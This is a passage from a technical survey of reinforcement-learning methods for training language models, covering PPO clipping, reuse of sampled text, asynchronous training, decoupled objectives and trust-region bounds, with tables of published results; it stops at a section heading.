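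In research on reasoning models, "sharpening" can mean making the model's most probable responses even more probable, whatever their reward, which was Choshen and colleagues' concern. It can also mean making correct responses more frequent when the model could already produce them occasionally. In the two-response example, raising both probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them would cut A from 20% to 0.4%, even though A has the higher reward. Training on the reward would instead make A, which the model could already produce, more common.

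Zhang and colleagues tested the first kind of sharpening by sampling from the base model as if they had raised the probability of each whole response to the fourth power. Accuracy rose by 2.4 points on MATH-500, a set of easier problems, compared with 13.3 points for GRPO. Accuracy on AIME did not improve consistently. This test is not conclusive alone, because the sampling method is approximate and worked poorly on long responses, nearly doubling the share with no final answer. But a second test supports the result. When Zhang and colleagues kept the "Alright" opening but inserted the base model's own top token at the points of disagreement, accuracy was only 14.7%, compared with 18.4% with the trained model's tokens. Greater confidence in the base model's preferences therefore accounts for only a small part of the gain.

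The second meaning has more support. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. It reports that base models already produce correct outputs when given 128 or 1,024 attempts, which suggests that training often makes success more frequent without making new problems solvable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this limit arises because training has no correct answer to reinforce when every sampled answer is wrong, and that a curriculum can take models beyond it.

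Training can even make some solutions harder to find. With 256 attempts per problem, Zhang and colleagues' mixture of base-model text and occasional trained-model tokens solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The mixture had nearly the same accuracy on a single attempt, so it kept most of the gain while preserving more of the base model's variety. (Each of its attempts takes more compute, because both models have to run at every step.)

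### Which assumptions survive, and which return with length

Ordinary text generation least fits the assumptions that rewards need to be discounted, that every action is equally uncertain, and that the environment is random. Starting from a pretrained model also weakens the argument about policy collapse, because the model already behaves usefully and its developers can restore that behaviour from a saved copy.

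A pretrained policy still learns from data it generates itself. Kakade and Langford (2002) give an example of a policy that stops visiting the states it needs to learn about, and a language model can similarly stop sampling alternative solutions. Training also still needs a baseline, and partial responses still differ in value.

The assumption that estimates are reliable only near the rollout policy also still holds, but its importance depends on length. At first sight, reasoning models seem to change very little during training. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models before and after training and finds almost identical next-token probabilities at more than 83% of positions after DAPO and more than 98% after SimpleRL, a recipe with stricter limits. The DAPO result is especially informative because DAPO has no KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting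 policy.

But changing a few tokens can alter the rest of a response. When Zhang and colleagues replaced about 4% of the base model's tokens, the average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. Such changes affect which partial responses the model reaches, and PPO's token-level ratios do not correct for this.

A second bound from Qi and colleagues shows how this problem can grow with response length. Their surrogate can overstate an improvement by at most $4R_{\max}$ times the total variation summed over a response, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. Suppose a fifth of all tokens are forks, and an update moves 1% of the probability at each fork and changes nothing else. The limit is then $0.4R_{\max}$ for a 50-token reply and $48R_{\max}$ for a 6,000-token solution. The true average reward cannot change by more than $2R_{\max}$, so the bound is not useful for the longer response,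 even though the update to each token is the same. Like their first bound, this one covers only the worst case.

Tool calls make transitions uncertain again, because a search engine, a test suite or a user returns text that the model did not choose and may reply differently to the same request next time. Copying the transcript may no longer be enough to return to an earlier state, because the model may have edited files or changed a database. In that case, sampling many continuations from one point requires restoring the whole environment. Tools can also provide rewards before the task ends, such as the number of tests passed. Wei and colleagues' bound on gradient noise grows with the number of actions. A long task with tools therefore has several of the features that originally justified a critic, even though the policy still starts from a pretrained model.

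## How often sampled text can be reused

The more updates PPO makes from one batch, the further the model moves from the rollout policy, and the more often clipping takes effect. The number of updates depends on how many *minibatches* the training software splits the batch into and how many *epochs*, or passes through all the minibatches, it runs. Each minibatch gives one update per epoch, so four epochs over eight minibatches give 32 updates and use every sample four times.

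Schulman and colleagues presented this reuse as the main difference between PPO and standard policy gradient methods, which make one update per sample. The extra updates took little computation in their control experiments, because the policy had only two hidden layers of 64 units. For a language model with billions of parameters, each further pass over a batch takes a lot of computation, so reuse is worthwhile only if generating new text takes enough computation by comparison.

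### The first update after sampling

On the first update after sampling, every probability ratio $\rho_t$ equals 1 and clipping has no effect, as long as the generation and training software agree. Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022), in *A2C is a special case of PPO*, derive the gradient for one action:

$$\nabla_\theta\big[\rho_t \hat{A}_t\big] = \rho_t \hat{A}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) = \hat{A}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

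This is the plain policy gradient. The older actor-critic method A2C uses the same gradient, so PPO with one update per batch is A2C, apart from secondary settings such as the optimizer. Huang and colleagues matched those settings and trained a model with each algorithm on a pole-balancing task. After 3,000 time steps, the two models were identical.

Clipping may take many updates to have an effect. Suppose each update raises the log-probability of a token with a positive advantage by 0.01. After 19 updates, the token's ratio is $e^{0.19} \approx 1.21$, so clipping at 1.2 removes its gradient from the 20th update. If training makes only four updates per batch, the ratio is 1.03 before the last one.

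### Updates per batch in published recipes

The first language-model recipes made far fewer updates per batch than the control experiments. So did *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator for research on learning from human feedback, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of ways to train on preferences.

| Recipe | Batch | Epochs | Minibatches | Updates per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman and colleagues, control | 2,048 time steps | 10 | 32 | 320 |
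| Ziegler and colleagues | 1,024 responses for style, 512 for summaries | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 512 or 256 responses, depending on model size | 4 | 1 or more | At least 4 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 512 responses | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| *AlpacaFarm* | 512 responses | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | 64 responses | 1 | 1 | 1 |

InstructGPT's training used each response only once but made eight updates per batch, so the responses in later minibatches came from a slightly out-of-date policy. A second epoch also repeats the noise in the same samples, which new samples would help to average out. The small number of updates per batch helps to explain why Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time in their RLHF runs.

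### Experiments with more updates

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of out-of-date samples. They used PPO to train a model with 410 million parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Every run made 256 updates, each on 512 new samples, but the number of minibatches the model generated at a time varied between runs, from 1 to 64. With 64, the model generated text only four times in the whole run. A larger reward model compared the summaries with human-written ones.

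The win rate was highest with one minibatch per round and nearly as high with two, then fell as the number grew. All the runs followed the same curve of win rate against KL divergence from the starting model. Older samples therefore slowed PPO's progress but did not increase the KL divergence needed to reach a given win rate.

Noukhovitch and colleagues tried one, two and three updates on each minibatch. With more updates, models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters reached a higher win rate from the same number of samples, but their KL divergence was higher at any given win rate. This test used Online DPO, not PPO. Online DPO samples two responses to a prompt and raises the probability of the response with the higher reward-model score relative to that of the other.

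*Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that running several epochs of PPO on each batch destabilized training. The researchers also tried generating 512 responses at a time while keeping minibatches of 64, which gives eight updates per batch. Training was faster but the results were somewhat worse. Using more responses for each update recovered most of the lost performance.

GRPO runs commonly make about four updates per batch of sampled text. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) raised this to 1,024, so a run of 4,096 updates generated text only four times. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, more and more tokens fell outside it, and accuracy levelled off at a lower value. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

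Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to responses with below-average rewards in which some token had become extremely improbable, with a ratio below 0.0001. Leaving those tokens out of training did not prevent the collapse, but leaving out the tokens after them did. Suppose one token's ratio is 0.0001 and the next token's is 0.9. If the earlier ratios are no higher than 1, the model is now at least 10,000 times less likely to write the text up to the second token, but GRPO still gives the second token nearly full weight. Token-level clipping cannot correct this, because it treats each ratio separately. They therefore proposed μ-GRPO, which combines the wider clipping range with a rule that drops any below-average response containing such an improbable token.

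| Model | Accuracy, GRPO with 4 updates | Accuracy, GRPO with 1,024 | Accuracy, μ-GRPO with 1,024 | Hours, GRPO with 4 | Hours, μ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% | 23.7 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% | 20.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% | 58.2 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% | 61.9 | 51.3 |

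The accuracies are averages over five sets of maths problems. Ordinary GRPO lost four to nine points when the number of updates rose to 1,024, and μ-GRPO recovered the lost accuracy on four of the five models. Tian and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint using the test problems, so differences of less than a point mean little. This choice can also hide a decline later in training. Occasional new samples still helped. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, μ-GRPO's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 45.7% when the model generated all its text at the start.

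### Asynchronous training

Samples can also become out of date even when each one is used only once. In asynchronous training, some processors generate text while others update the model, so the model has usually changed by the time a response reaches the trainer. The alternative is to leave one group of processors idle while the other works. Idle time is worse in long agent tasks, where a few slow responses can hold up the batch.

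Noukhovitch and colleagues trained models asynchronously, on responses that were one update old. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot beat human-written responses 57.2% of the time with either synchronous or asynchronous training, but the asynchronous run took 38% less time. On grade-school maths, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 52.6% with asynchronous training and 52.2% with synchronous training, and the asynchronous run took 41% less time. Both comparisons used Online DPO, which had tolerated old samples much better than PPO or RLOO in the earlier tests.

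The delay is often longer than one update. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) explains that the trainer keeps making updates both while the model generates a response and while the finished response waits for training. Some systems also update the generating model partway through a response, so different segments come from different versions. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on a reasoning model, estimates the number of versions by dividing the number of responses in progress by the batch size. With 4,096 responses in progress and batches of 1,024, a typical response involves four versions. Training was less stable at that setting, so the developers kept the estimate at two or below and made only one update per batch.

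Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stable Asynchrony* that long delays cause harm because a few old responses acquire very large importance weights and dominate the update, which makes the gradient much noisier. Their remedy includes taking smaller steps when this happens, and they report stable training on samples up to 128 steps old. *DORA* (2026) instead sets a maximum age for samples. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) avoids the problem by keeping all the data on-policy while still overlapping generation and training.

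### Differences between generation and training software

Numerical differences between the generation and training software can move probability ratios away from 1 even when a response comes from the current version of the model. Developers often use separate programs for generation and training because specialized generation software is much faster. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model generated text 12 times as fast in vLLM, a generation library, as in a popular training library.

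Suppose the generation software gives a rare token a probability of 0.0010 and the training software gives it 0.0013. The token's ratio is 1.3 before any update. If its advantage is positive, clipping at 1.2 removes its gradient even though the model has not changed.

Developers can avoid this by recomputing every token's probability with the training software and using the result as the denominator. The ratios then start at 1, but they no longer correct for the difference between the policy in the training software and the one that generated the text.

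### The decoupled objective

The denominator of the ratio has two jobs in PPO, as Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021) pointed out in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*. It corrects for samples that came from another policy, which requires the probabilities of the rollout policy. It also limits how fast the policy changes, and any recent version of the policy can do that. The *decoupled objective* uses a different policy for each job:

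$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{roll}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

$\pi_{\mathrm{roll}}$ is the rollout policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}$, the *proximal policy*, is the recent version of the model used as the reference for clipping. Suppose a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.20 when an old version of the model generated it, 0.26 at the start of the current round of updates, and 0.28 now.

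| Policy in the denominator | Ratio that the clip tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout policy for both jobs | 0.28/0.20 = 1.40 | Clipping removes the gradient |
| Recent policy for both jobs | 0.28/0.26 = 1.08 | The token has a weight of 1.08, which is too low |
| Decoupled | 0.28/0.26 = 1.08 | The token has the correct weight, 1.30 × 1.08 = 1.40 |

Hilton and colleagues tested the three versions on 16 video games by delaying the use of samples. Using the recent policy for both purposes made training highly unstable even with short delays. Using the rollout policy for both held back learning when the delay was short, but made training more stable when samples were very old. The decoupled objective lost little performance until samples were about eight iterations (over 500,000 time steps) old.

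Developers of asynchronous systems have since applied the decoupled objective to language models. Fakoor and colleagues used it with GRPO on grade-school maths, with rollouts up to ten versions old. They compared it with their own method, P3O, which adjusts to how much usable information remains in each batch. GRPO led midway through training, but P3O finished ahead, at 0.61 to 0.51. Decoupling therefore doesn't remove all the harm from old samples. When Qi and colleagues tested DPPO, the choice of anchor also affected stability.

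### One response at a time

The decoupled objective is harder to apply when several versions of the model contribute to one response, because developers would have to store every version to recompute the original probabilities with the training software. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, instead divide the current probability of each token by the one the generation software recorded when it sampled the token. This single ratio reflects both the age of the sample and the numerical difference between the two programs.

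Their method, SAO, weights each token's gradient by this ratio and drops the token if the ratio is outside a set range, whatever the sign of its advantage. PPO removes the gradient only when the ratio is above its range and the advantage is positive, or below its range and the advantage is negative. Hou and colleagues call their rule stricter, but the range in their maths experiments was 0.7 to 6, so its upper limit was much looser than PPO's usual 1.2.

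SAO also samples only one response per prompt. GRPO can't use any response in a group until the slowest one is finished, while the finished ones become more out of date. Without a group average, SAO needs a critic to provide the baseline. It makes two critic updates for every policy update, so it reuses samples for the critic but not for the policy.

Hou and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve maths problems using Python. Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps. Its ratios used the latest policy as the denominator, much like the version that Hilton and colleagues found unstable. *VAPO*'s form of PPO collapsed after about 90 steps, although clipping had removed almost no tokens.

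GRPO with SAO's token rule trained stably and scored 93.5% on AIME 2025 and 27.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. The full SAO method scored 97.3% and 29.8%. The token rule thus seems to account for most of the stability, and the single responses and critic for a smaller gain in accuracy. When Hou and colleagues replaced the critic with an average of recent rewards for each prompt, the AIME score fell to 79.8%. They did not test the decoupled objective, so the results don't show whether their simpler ratio works better than it does.

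Z.AI used SAO to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. The critic needed extensive pretraining in the original experiments, but *Li²SAO* (2026) describes a lighter version that initializes the critic from the policy instead.

### When reuse saves time

Generation is slow, but it doesn't always take most of the training time. In the standard GRPO runs by Tian and colleagues, it took 37% to 67% of the total time. If generation takes a share $g$ of a cycle that uses each response once, a second pass over the same batch takes only $1-g$ times as long as a full cycle, because it skips generation. The second pass saves time only if it improves the model by more than $1-g$ times as much as a full cycle with new samples would. This threshold is 33% of a full cycle's improvement when $g$ is 0.67, and 63% when $g$ is 0.37.

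μ-GRPO saved time by switching between generation and training only four times instead of 1,024, and by freeing memory during generation so that the software could produce more responses in parallel. It used the same number of responses as standard GRPO and trained on each at most once.

In asynchronous training, the value of reuse depends on which processors would otherwise be idle. If the trainer is waiting for responses, a second pass need not lengthen the run. If training is the slower part, a second pass delays it further, and the spare generation capacity is better used for new samples. In one summarization run by Noukhovitch and colleagues, training took twice as long as generation. They used the spare capacity to generate four responses per prompt instead of two and trained on only the best and worst. The model reached the same win rate 2.5 times as fast as with synchronous training,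 but with a higher KL divergence.

Two other papers report larger benefits from old samples. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* claims that storing and reusing responces can greatly reduce compute while maintaining accuracy. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that an off-policy method matched or beat GRPO on maths and programming with fewer samples. Reuse could save the most when training agents, because their long rollouts take the most compute, but long rollouts also give policy drift more steps to build up.

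## Whether clipping kept control policies in a trust region

When PPO reuses a batch, it relies on clipping to keep the policy close to the one that generated the samples. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups tested this on simulated control tasks and found probability ratios far outside the clipping range, although the average KL divergence could stay small.

### Why clipping cannot bound the ratio

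Clipping removes a sample's gradient only after its ratio has crossed the limit, so it cannot restrict the step that crosses the limit. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) that the size of a step depends on the steepness of the surrogate and on the optimizer, so one step can take the policy arbitrarily far.

A sample's ratio can also keep changing after clipping removes its gradient, because updates from other samples change the same parameters. Suppose a robot chooses between stepping and standing still, and initially steps with probability 0.2 in each of two positions. Its policy has one parameter, $\theta$, which starts at 0. The log-odds of stepping increase by $\theta$ in the first position and $\theta/4$ in the second. The batch contains one step from each position, both with an advantage of +1, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2.

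| $\theta$ | Ratio of first sample | Ratio of second sample | Samples that still raise $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Both |
| 0.23 | 1.20 | 1.05 | Second only |
| 0.93 | 1.94 | 1.20 | Neither |

The first sample's ratio reaches the limit early, and the sample stops contributing to the gradient. The second sample's ratio has hardly changed by then, so its gradient keeps raising $\theta$ until its ratio is 1.2, at which point the first ratio is 1.94. Beyond that point the objective is flat, so there is no gradient to reduce $\theta$, and an optimizer with momentum can increase it further.

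*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) proves that a small enough gradient step moves a clipped ratio further outside the clipping range whenever the gradient of the whole objective pushes the ratio up for a positive advantage or down for a negative one. This condition held for 25% to 45% of samples across the paper's benchmark tasks.

They also show that a bounded ratio would not bound the KL divergence with three or more actions. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the policy samples the first. An update changes them to 0.22, 0.779 and 0.001. The sampled action's ratio is 1.1, but the KL divergence is 2.1, and it grows without limit as the last probability approaches zero.

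### Measured ratios and KL divergence

Wang and colleagues trained PPO with a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 on six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. On Hopper, Reacher and Walker2d, over 30% of the ratios were outside this range after the updates on a batch. The largest ratio exceeded 4 on almost all the tasks, and the largest KL divergence in any state grew during training.

Engstrom and colleagues measured the same quantities on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged figure. PPO's largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit here too, but its average KL divergence stayed within the 0.07 bound they set for TRPO. These results are consistent because an average over states can stay low while a few states change drastically. On this task, well-tuned PPO stayed in roughly the kind of trust region that TRPO enforces in practice, but not the stricter one in TRPO's theorem.

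The KL divergence depended on more than clipping. Engstrom and colleagues also trained PPO-M, a version that kept clipping but omitted various additions in OpenAI's code. Its KL divergence rose throughout training, while standard PPO's peaked about halfway through and then fell. One of the omitted additions gradually lowers the learning rate, which would make policy changes smaller late in training.

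### How much of PPO's lead came from clipping

Engstrom and colleagues list nine such additions that the original PPO paper barely mentions or omits. They include scaling the rewards, normalizing the observations, limiting the size of the gradient, initializing the networks in a particular way, and clipping the critic's predictions. Most of them would work with any policy gradient method, and the standard TRPO code lacked them.

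The researchers trained PPO and TRPO with and without the additions to separate the effect of the additions from that of the algorithm. They also trained PPO without clipping. Each score is the average reward of at least 80 trained policies.

| Method | Additions | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO-M | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO+ | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
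| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without clipping | Best combination found | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Standard PPO beat standard TRPO on all three tasks, by 220 to 501 points. When neither had the additions, PPO led by about 90 to 100 points on two tasks and trailed by 56 on Walker2d. When both had them, TRPO scored clearly higher than PPO on Humanoid. The additions therefore account for much of the lead that researchers had credited to clipping.

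Engstrom and colleagues conclude that clipping is unnecessary for high performance. PPO without clipping matched standard PPO on Humanoid, but on Walker2d it scored 425 points lower, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The researchers also tuned the unclipped version separately, choosing policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower than PPO's and 1.4 to 4.5 times lower than PPO-M's. Small steps seem to have partly replaced the clipping that PPO uses at higher learning rates.

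Learning rates may also explain why Wang and colleagues found clipping indispensable, whereas Engstrom and colleagues found it partly replaceable. When Wang and colleagues removed clipping, or widened the range by setting $\epsilon$ to 0.6, ratios and KL divergences grew much larger and training failed on every task. They list a single learning rate, 0.0003, for their MuJoCo experiments, which is 4 to 15 times the rates that Engstrom and colleagues found best without clipping.

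Limiting policy change may also protect against errors that the trust-region argument leaves out, since that argument depends on the surrogate being accurate near the rollout policy. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), which examined PPO and TRPO, found that the gradient estimates used in practice correlated poorly with the true gradient, and that the surrogate often did not match the true reward, so a step could raise the surrogate and lower the reward. If much of each update is noise, small updates limit the damage whether or not the policy has left a trust region.

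### Repairs to the clipped objective

Wang and colleagues proposed two changes. The first, called *rollback*, replaces the flat part of the objective with a slope in the opposite direction. For a positive advantage and a ratio above $1+\epsilon$, the sample's term becomes

$$\big[-\alpha r_t + (1+\alpha)(1+\epsilon)\big]\hat{A}_t,$$

so a ratio that has gone too far now has a gradient pulling it back. In the two-sample example, with $\alpha = 0.3$, the first sample's pull at the limit is stronger than the second sample's push. Training stops with ratios of 1.20 and 1.05, which keeps the first within bounds but also prevents most of the improvement that the second would have made.

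The second change, which Wang and colleagues call TR-PPO, removes a sample's gradient when the KL divergence in its state passes a limit $\delta$, regardless of the sample's ratio. It has the same weakness as ordinary clipping, since samples from other states can still push the policy further past the limit. Their final method, Truly PPO, therefore subtracts $\alpha$ times the KL divergence from a sample's term once the divergence exceeds $\delta$ and the term has improved.

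| Task | PPO | PPO with rollback | TR-PPO | Truly PPO | PPO with adaptive KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,621 | 7,344 | 6,511 | 6,857 | 3,612 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,600 | 4,618 | 5,047 | 5,159 | 4,868 |
| Walker2d | 3,276 | 3,850 | 3,635 | 4,085 | 3,524 |
| Hopper | 2,849 | 3,014 | 2,963 | 3,264 | 3,019 |
| Swimmer | 100.1 | 116.1 | 98.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Reacher | −6.7 | −7.8 | −6.4 | −6.4 | −6.8 |

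Averaged over the last 40% of training in ten runs per task, Truly PPO earned 25% more reward than PPO on Walker2d and 15% more on Hopper. It also reached a reward of 3,000 on Walker2d after 244,000 time steps, compared with 454,000 for PPO. On the two simplest tasks, it performed about the same as PPO or slightly worse.

The gains may come from better control of the policy change. They may also come from exploration, because the methods that used KL divergence also kept their actions more varied. TRPO's guarantee of improvement doesn't explain the gains. It holds for Truly PPO only if the limit applies to the state with the largest KL divergence and $\alpha$ equals the very large coefficient from TRPO's bound, but the experiments used $\alpha = 5$.

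Wang and colleagues also tested PPO's objective without the minimum, so that clipping removes the gradient on both sides of the range. Training failed on all the tasks. The gradient that corrects a sample's change in the wrong direction is evidently essential to the clipped objective.

A simpler precaution is *early stopping on KL*. The software estimates the average KL divergence from the rollout policy after each update or each pass over the batch, and skips the remaining updates if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends tracking this estimate even with clipping, to detect destructive changes. Stopping ends the updates for all samples at once, so one sample cannot keep changing another's ratio. With a threshold of 0.01, the two-sample example would end with ratios of 1.42 and 1.10. Early stopping cannot undo a step that went too far,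 and the average can stay low even when the policy changes a lot in a few states. Of the methods that Wang and colleagues tested, TR-PPO is the most similar, but its results don't show how well stopping the whole batch would work.

### Tasks where clipping fails and a KL penalty succeeds

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) returned to the KL penalty that the original PPO paper had offered as an alternative to clipping. They built small problems to expose weaknesses that don't show up on the standard benchmarks.

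In one example, the policy chooses a single number, and only numbers in a narrow interval earn a meaningful reward. The policy samples from a normal distribution, which at first moves to the interval and narrows around it. As the distribution narrows, unusual samples produce larger gradients, until one update moves the policy out of the interval. Clipping cannot pull the policy back before the next batch, which then contains almost nothing to learn from. A KL penalty made this failure less severe because it can pull the policy back while the old batch is still in use.

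Another problem has 100 discrete actions. Half earn nothing, nearly all the rest earn about 0.5, and one earns 1 on average. If a batch misses the best action, training raises the probability of the mediocre ones, which makes the next batch even less likely to include the best one. With 100 equally likely actions, a batch of 64 samples would miss the best one 53% of the time. PPO with clipping settled on a mediocre action in about half the runs. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 100 still left 15% of runs stuck, whereas a KL penalty succeeded in all 20 runs. With 1,000 actions, the penalty found the best action in about 30% of runs and clipping in fewer than 10%.

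Hsu and colleagues found that when they replaced the bell curve with a Beta distribution, which covers a fixed range of actions, the KL penalty did as well as clipping or better on most MuJoCo tasks. They conclude that clipping's advantage is limited to MuJoCo tasks with bell-curve policies. The advantage seems uneven even there, since in Wang and colleagues' table the adaptive penalty beat ordinary PPO on three of the six tasks but scored little more than half as much on Humanoid.

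### The PPO loss in a larger comparison

The strongest results in PPO's favour come from Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues at Google (2020). For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, they implemented more than 50 design choices in one program and trained over 250,000 policies on five MuJoCo tasks. They varied related choices together at random because, for example, the best learning rate may depend on the loss. For each option they reported the 95th percentile of performance, roughly what a developer could expect after trying 20 random settings.

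This design avoids much of the difficulty of comparing separately written programs. The researchers tested six policy losses, including the plain policy gradient and V-trace, which limits the importance weights but does not otherwise restrain the policy. The PPO loss did best on four of the five tasks and was among the best on HalfCheetah. With each loss at its own best settings, PPO still led on the two hardest tasks, Ant and Humanoid. The plain policy gradient and V-trace did worst on every task, which the researchers attribute to samples going out of date during repeated passes. The remaining settings came from a configuration close to PPO's defaults, which may have helped PPO somewhat.

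Andrychowicz and colleagues found that clipping with $\epsilon$ at 0.2 or 0.3 worked reasonably well on every task they tested, though 0.1 or 0.5 was better on some. They recommend starting at 0.25. They also added KL penalties and limits to the PPO loss and found no significant benefit except on HalfCheetah, where the exact limit hardly mattered. They suggest that the PPO loss already enforces a trust region, which would make a further limit redundant. Engstrom and colleagues' measurements support this explanation only for the average KL divergence. The lack of benefit from adding KL penalties is also compatible with Hsu and colleagues' results, because their KL penalty replaced clipping instead of supplementing it.

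### Clipping as a brake, and the gap for text

In practice, clipping restrains each sample's effect on the policy, which makes it possible to train for many passes over a batch at a higher learning rate than would otherwise be workable. How far the policy moves still depends on the learning rate, the number of updates and how strongly the samples affect one another.

None of these experiments trained a language model. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) repeats for language models that clipping cannot guarantee a trust region, but cites the control studies as evidence. The argument about shared parameters does apply to text, since one network produces every token's probability, but the size of the effect could be quite different. Engstrom and colleagues made ten passes over each batch with small networks that started from random weights. The early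 RLHF recipes made only a handful of updates to a pretrained model, so other samples had less opportunity to push a clipped ratio further.

The largest ratios are also hard to compare between control and language models. A robot's action usually combines several joint movements, and its ratio is the product of their ratios. Humanoid has 17 joint movements, so a 9% increase in each one's ratio, starting from 1, gives a ratio above 4 for the whole action. A token has no such components. But a batch of 512 responses with 200 tokens each has 50 times as many samples as a typical control batch of 2,048, and its most extreme ratio may be larger for that reason alone. It would be more informative to measure the share of tokens outside the range and the KL divergence per update at several learning rates. Comparing language models trained with and without clipping would also require tuning the learning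 rate separately for each.

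## Ratio clipping over a large vocabulary

The main objection to clipping in language models is that a fixed limit on the probability ratio restricts rare tokens too much and common ones too little, as Qi and colleagues argue. Developers have tried several remedies, and the one that did best in the largest comparison never drops a token.

### What one token's ratio measures

Let $p$ be a token's probability under the rollout policy and $p'$ its probability under the current policy, so the ratio is $\rho = p'/p$. Summing over the vocabulary shows why the total variation $D$ is half the average distance of the ratio from 1:

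$$D = \tfrac12 \sum |p' - p| = \tfrac12 \sum p\,\Big|\frac{p'}{p} - 1\Big| = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{old}}\big[\,|\rho - 1|\,\big].$$

The average is over tokens drawn from the rollout policy, but PPO uses only one of them. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, it in effect estimates $D$ from that token and checks whether the estimate exceeds 0.1.

The estimate is correct on average but can be far off for any single token. Take the two changes from the earlier example, a rare token rising from 0.0001 to 0.01 and a common one falling from 0.99 to 0.80, and suppose each time that all the other tokens change by a common factor to keep the total at 1:

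| Change | Token sampled | How often | Ratio | Estimate of $D$ | True $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token rises | The rare token | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 49.5 | 0.0099 |
| Rare token rises | Any other | 9,999 in 10,000 | 0.990 | 0.005 | 0.0099 |
| Common token falls | The common token | 99 in 100 | 0.808 | 0.096 | 0.19 |
| Common token falls | Any other | 1 in 100 | 20 | 9.5 | 0.19 |

Total variation cannot exceed 1, so an estimate of 49.5 is far too high. For the common token, the estimate of 0.096 is just below PPO's threshold of 0.1, although the true value is nearly twice that threshold.

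Small numerical errors cause the same problem. Qi and colleagues ran a 30-billion-parameter model in both the generation and training software, using identical parameters. The ratios of improbable tokens varied widely, while the total variation stayed stable.

### Why the bound tightens with length

The surrogate objective treats each token's change as if the rollout policy would write the rest of the response. For a response of up to $T$ tokens with reward $R$, Qi and colleagues show that it overstates the true improvement by exactly

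$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{old}}\Big[R \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\rho_t - 1)\Big(1 - \prod_{j>t} \rho_j\Big)\Big].$$

A term is zero unless the policy has changed both at token $t$ and somewhere later. If the total variation is at most $D_{\max}$ at every position, the first factor averages at most $2D_{\max}$ in size and the second at most $2(T-t)D_{\max}$. Adding up the products gives the penalty in their first bound, $2R_{\max}\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2$. The square of the length appears because a longer response has more tokens that can change and more text after each change. For large changes, a better limit on the second factor is 2, since total variation never exceeds 1. This gives the penalty in their second bound, $4R_{\max}$ times the summed total variation, which grows only in proportion to length. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a total variation of 0.001 at every token, the two penalties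 are:

| Response length | Penalty with squared length | Penalty with summed variation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 tokens | 2.0 | 4 |
| 10,000 tokens | 200 | 40 |

Neither bound guarantees anything at 1,000 tokens, because a success rate cannot fall by more than 1. Practical limits on policy change are far looser than 0.001, and experiments have to justify them.

### Divergence proximal policy optimization

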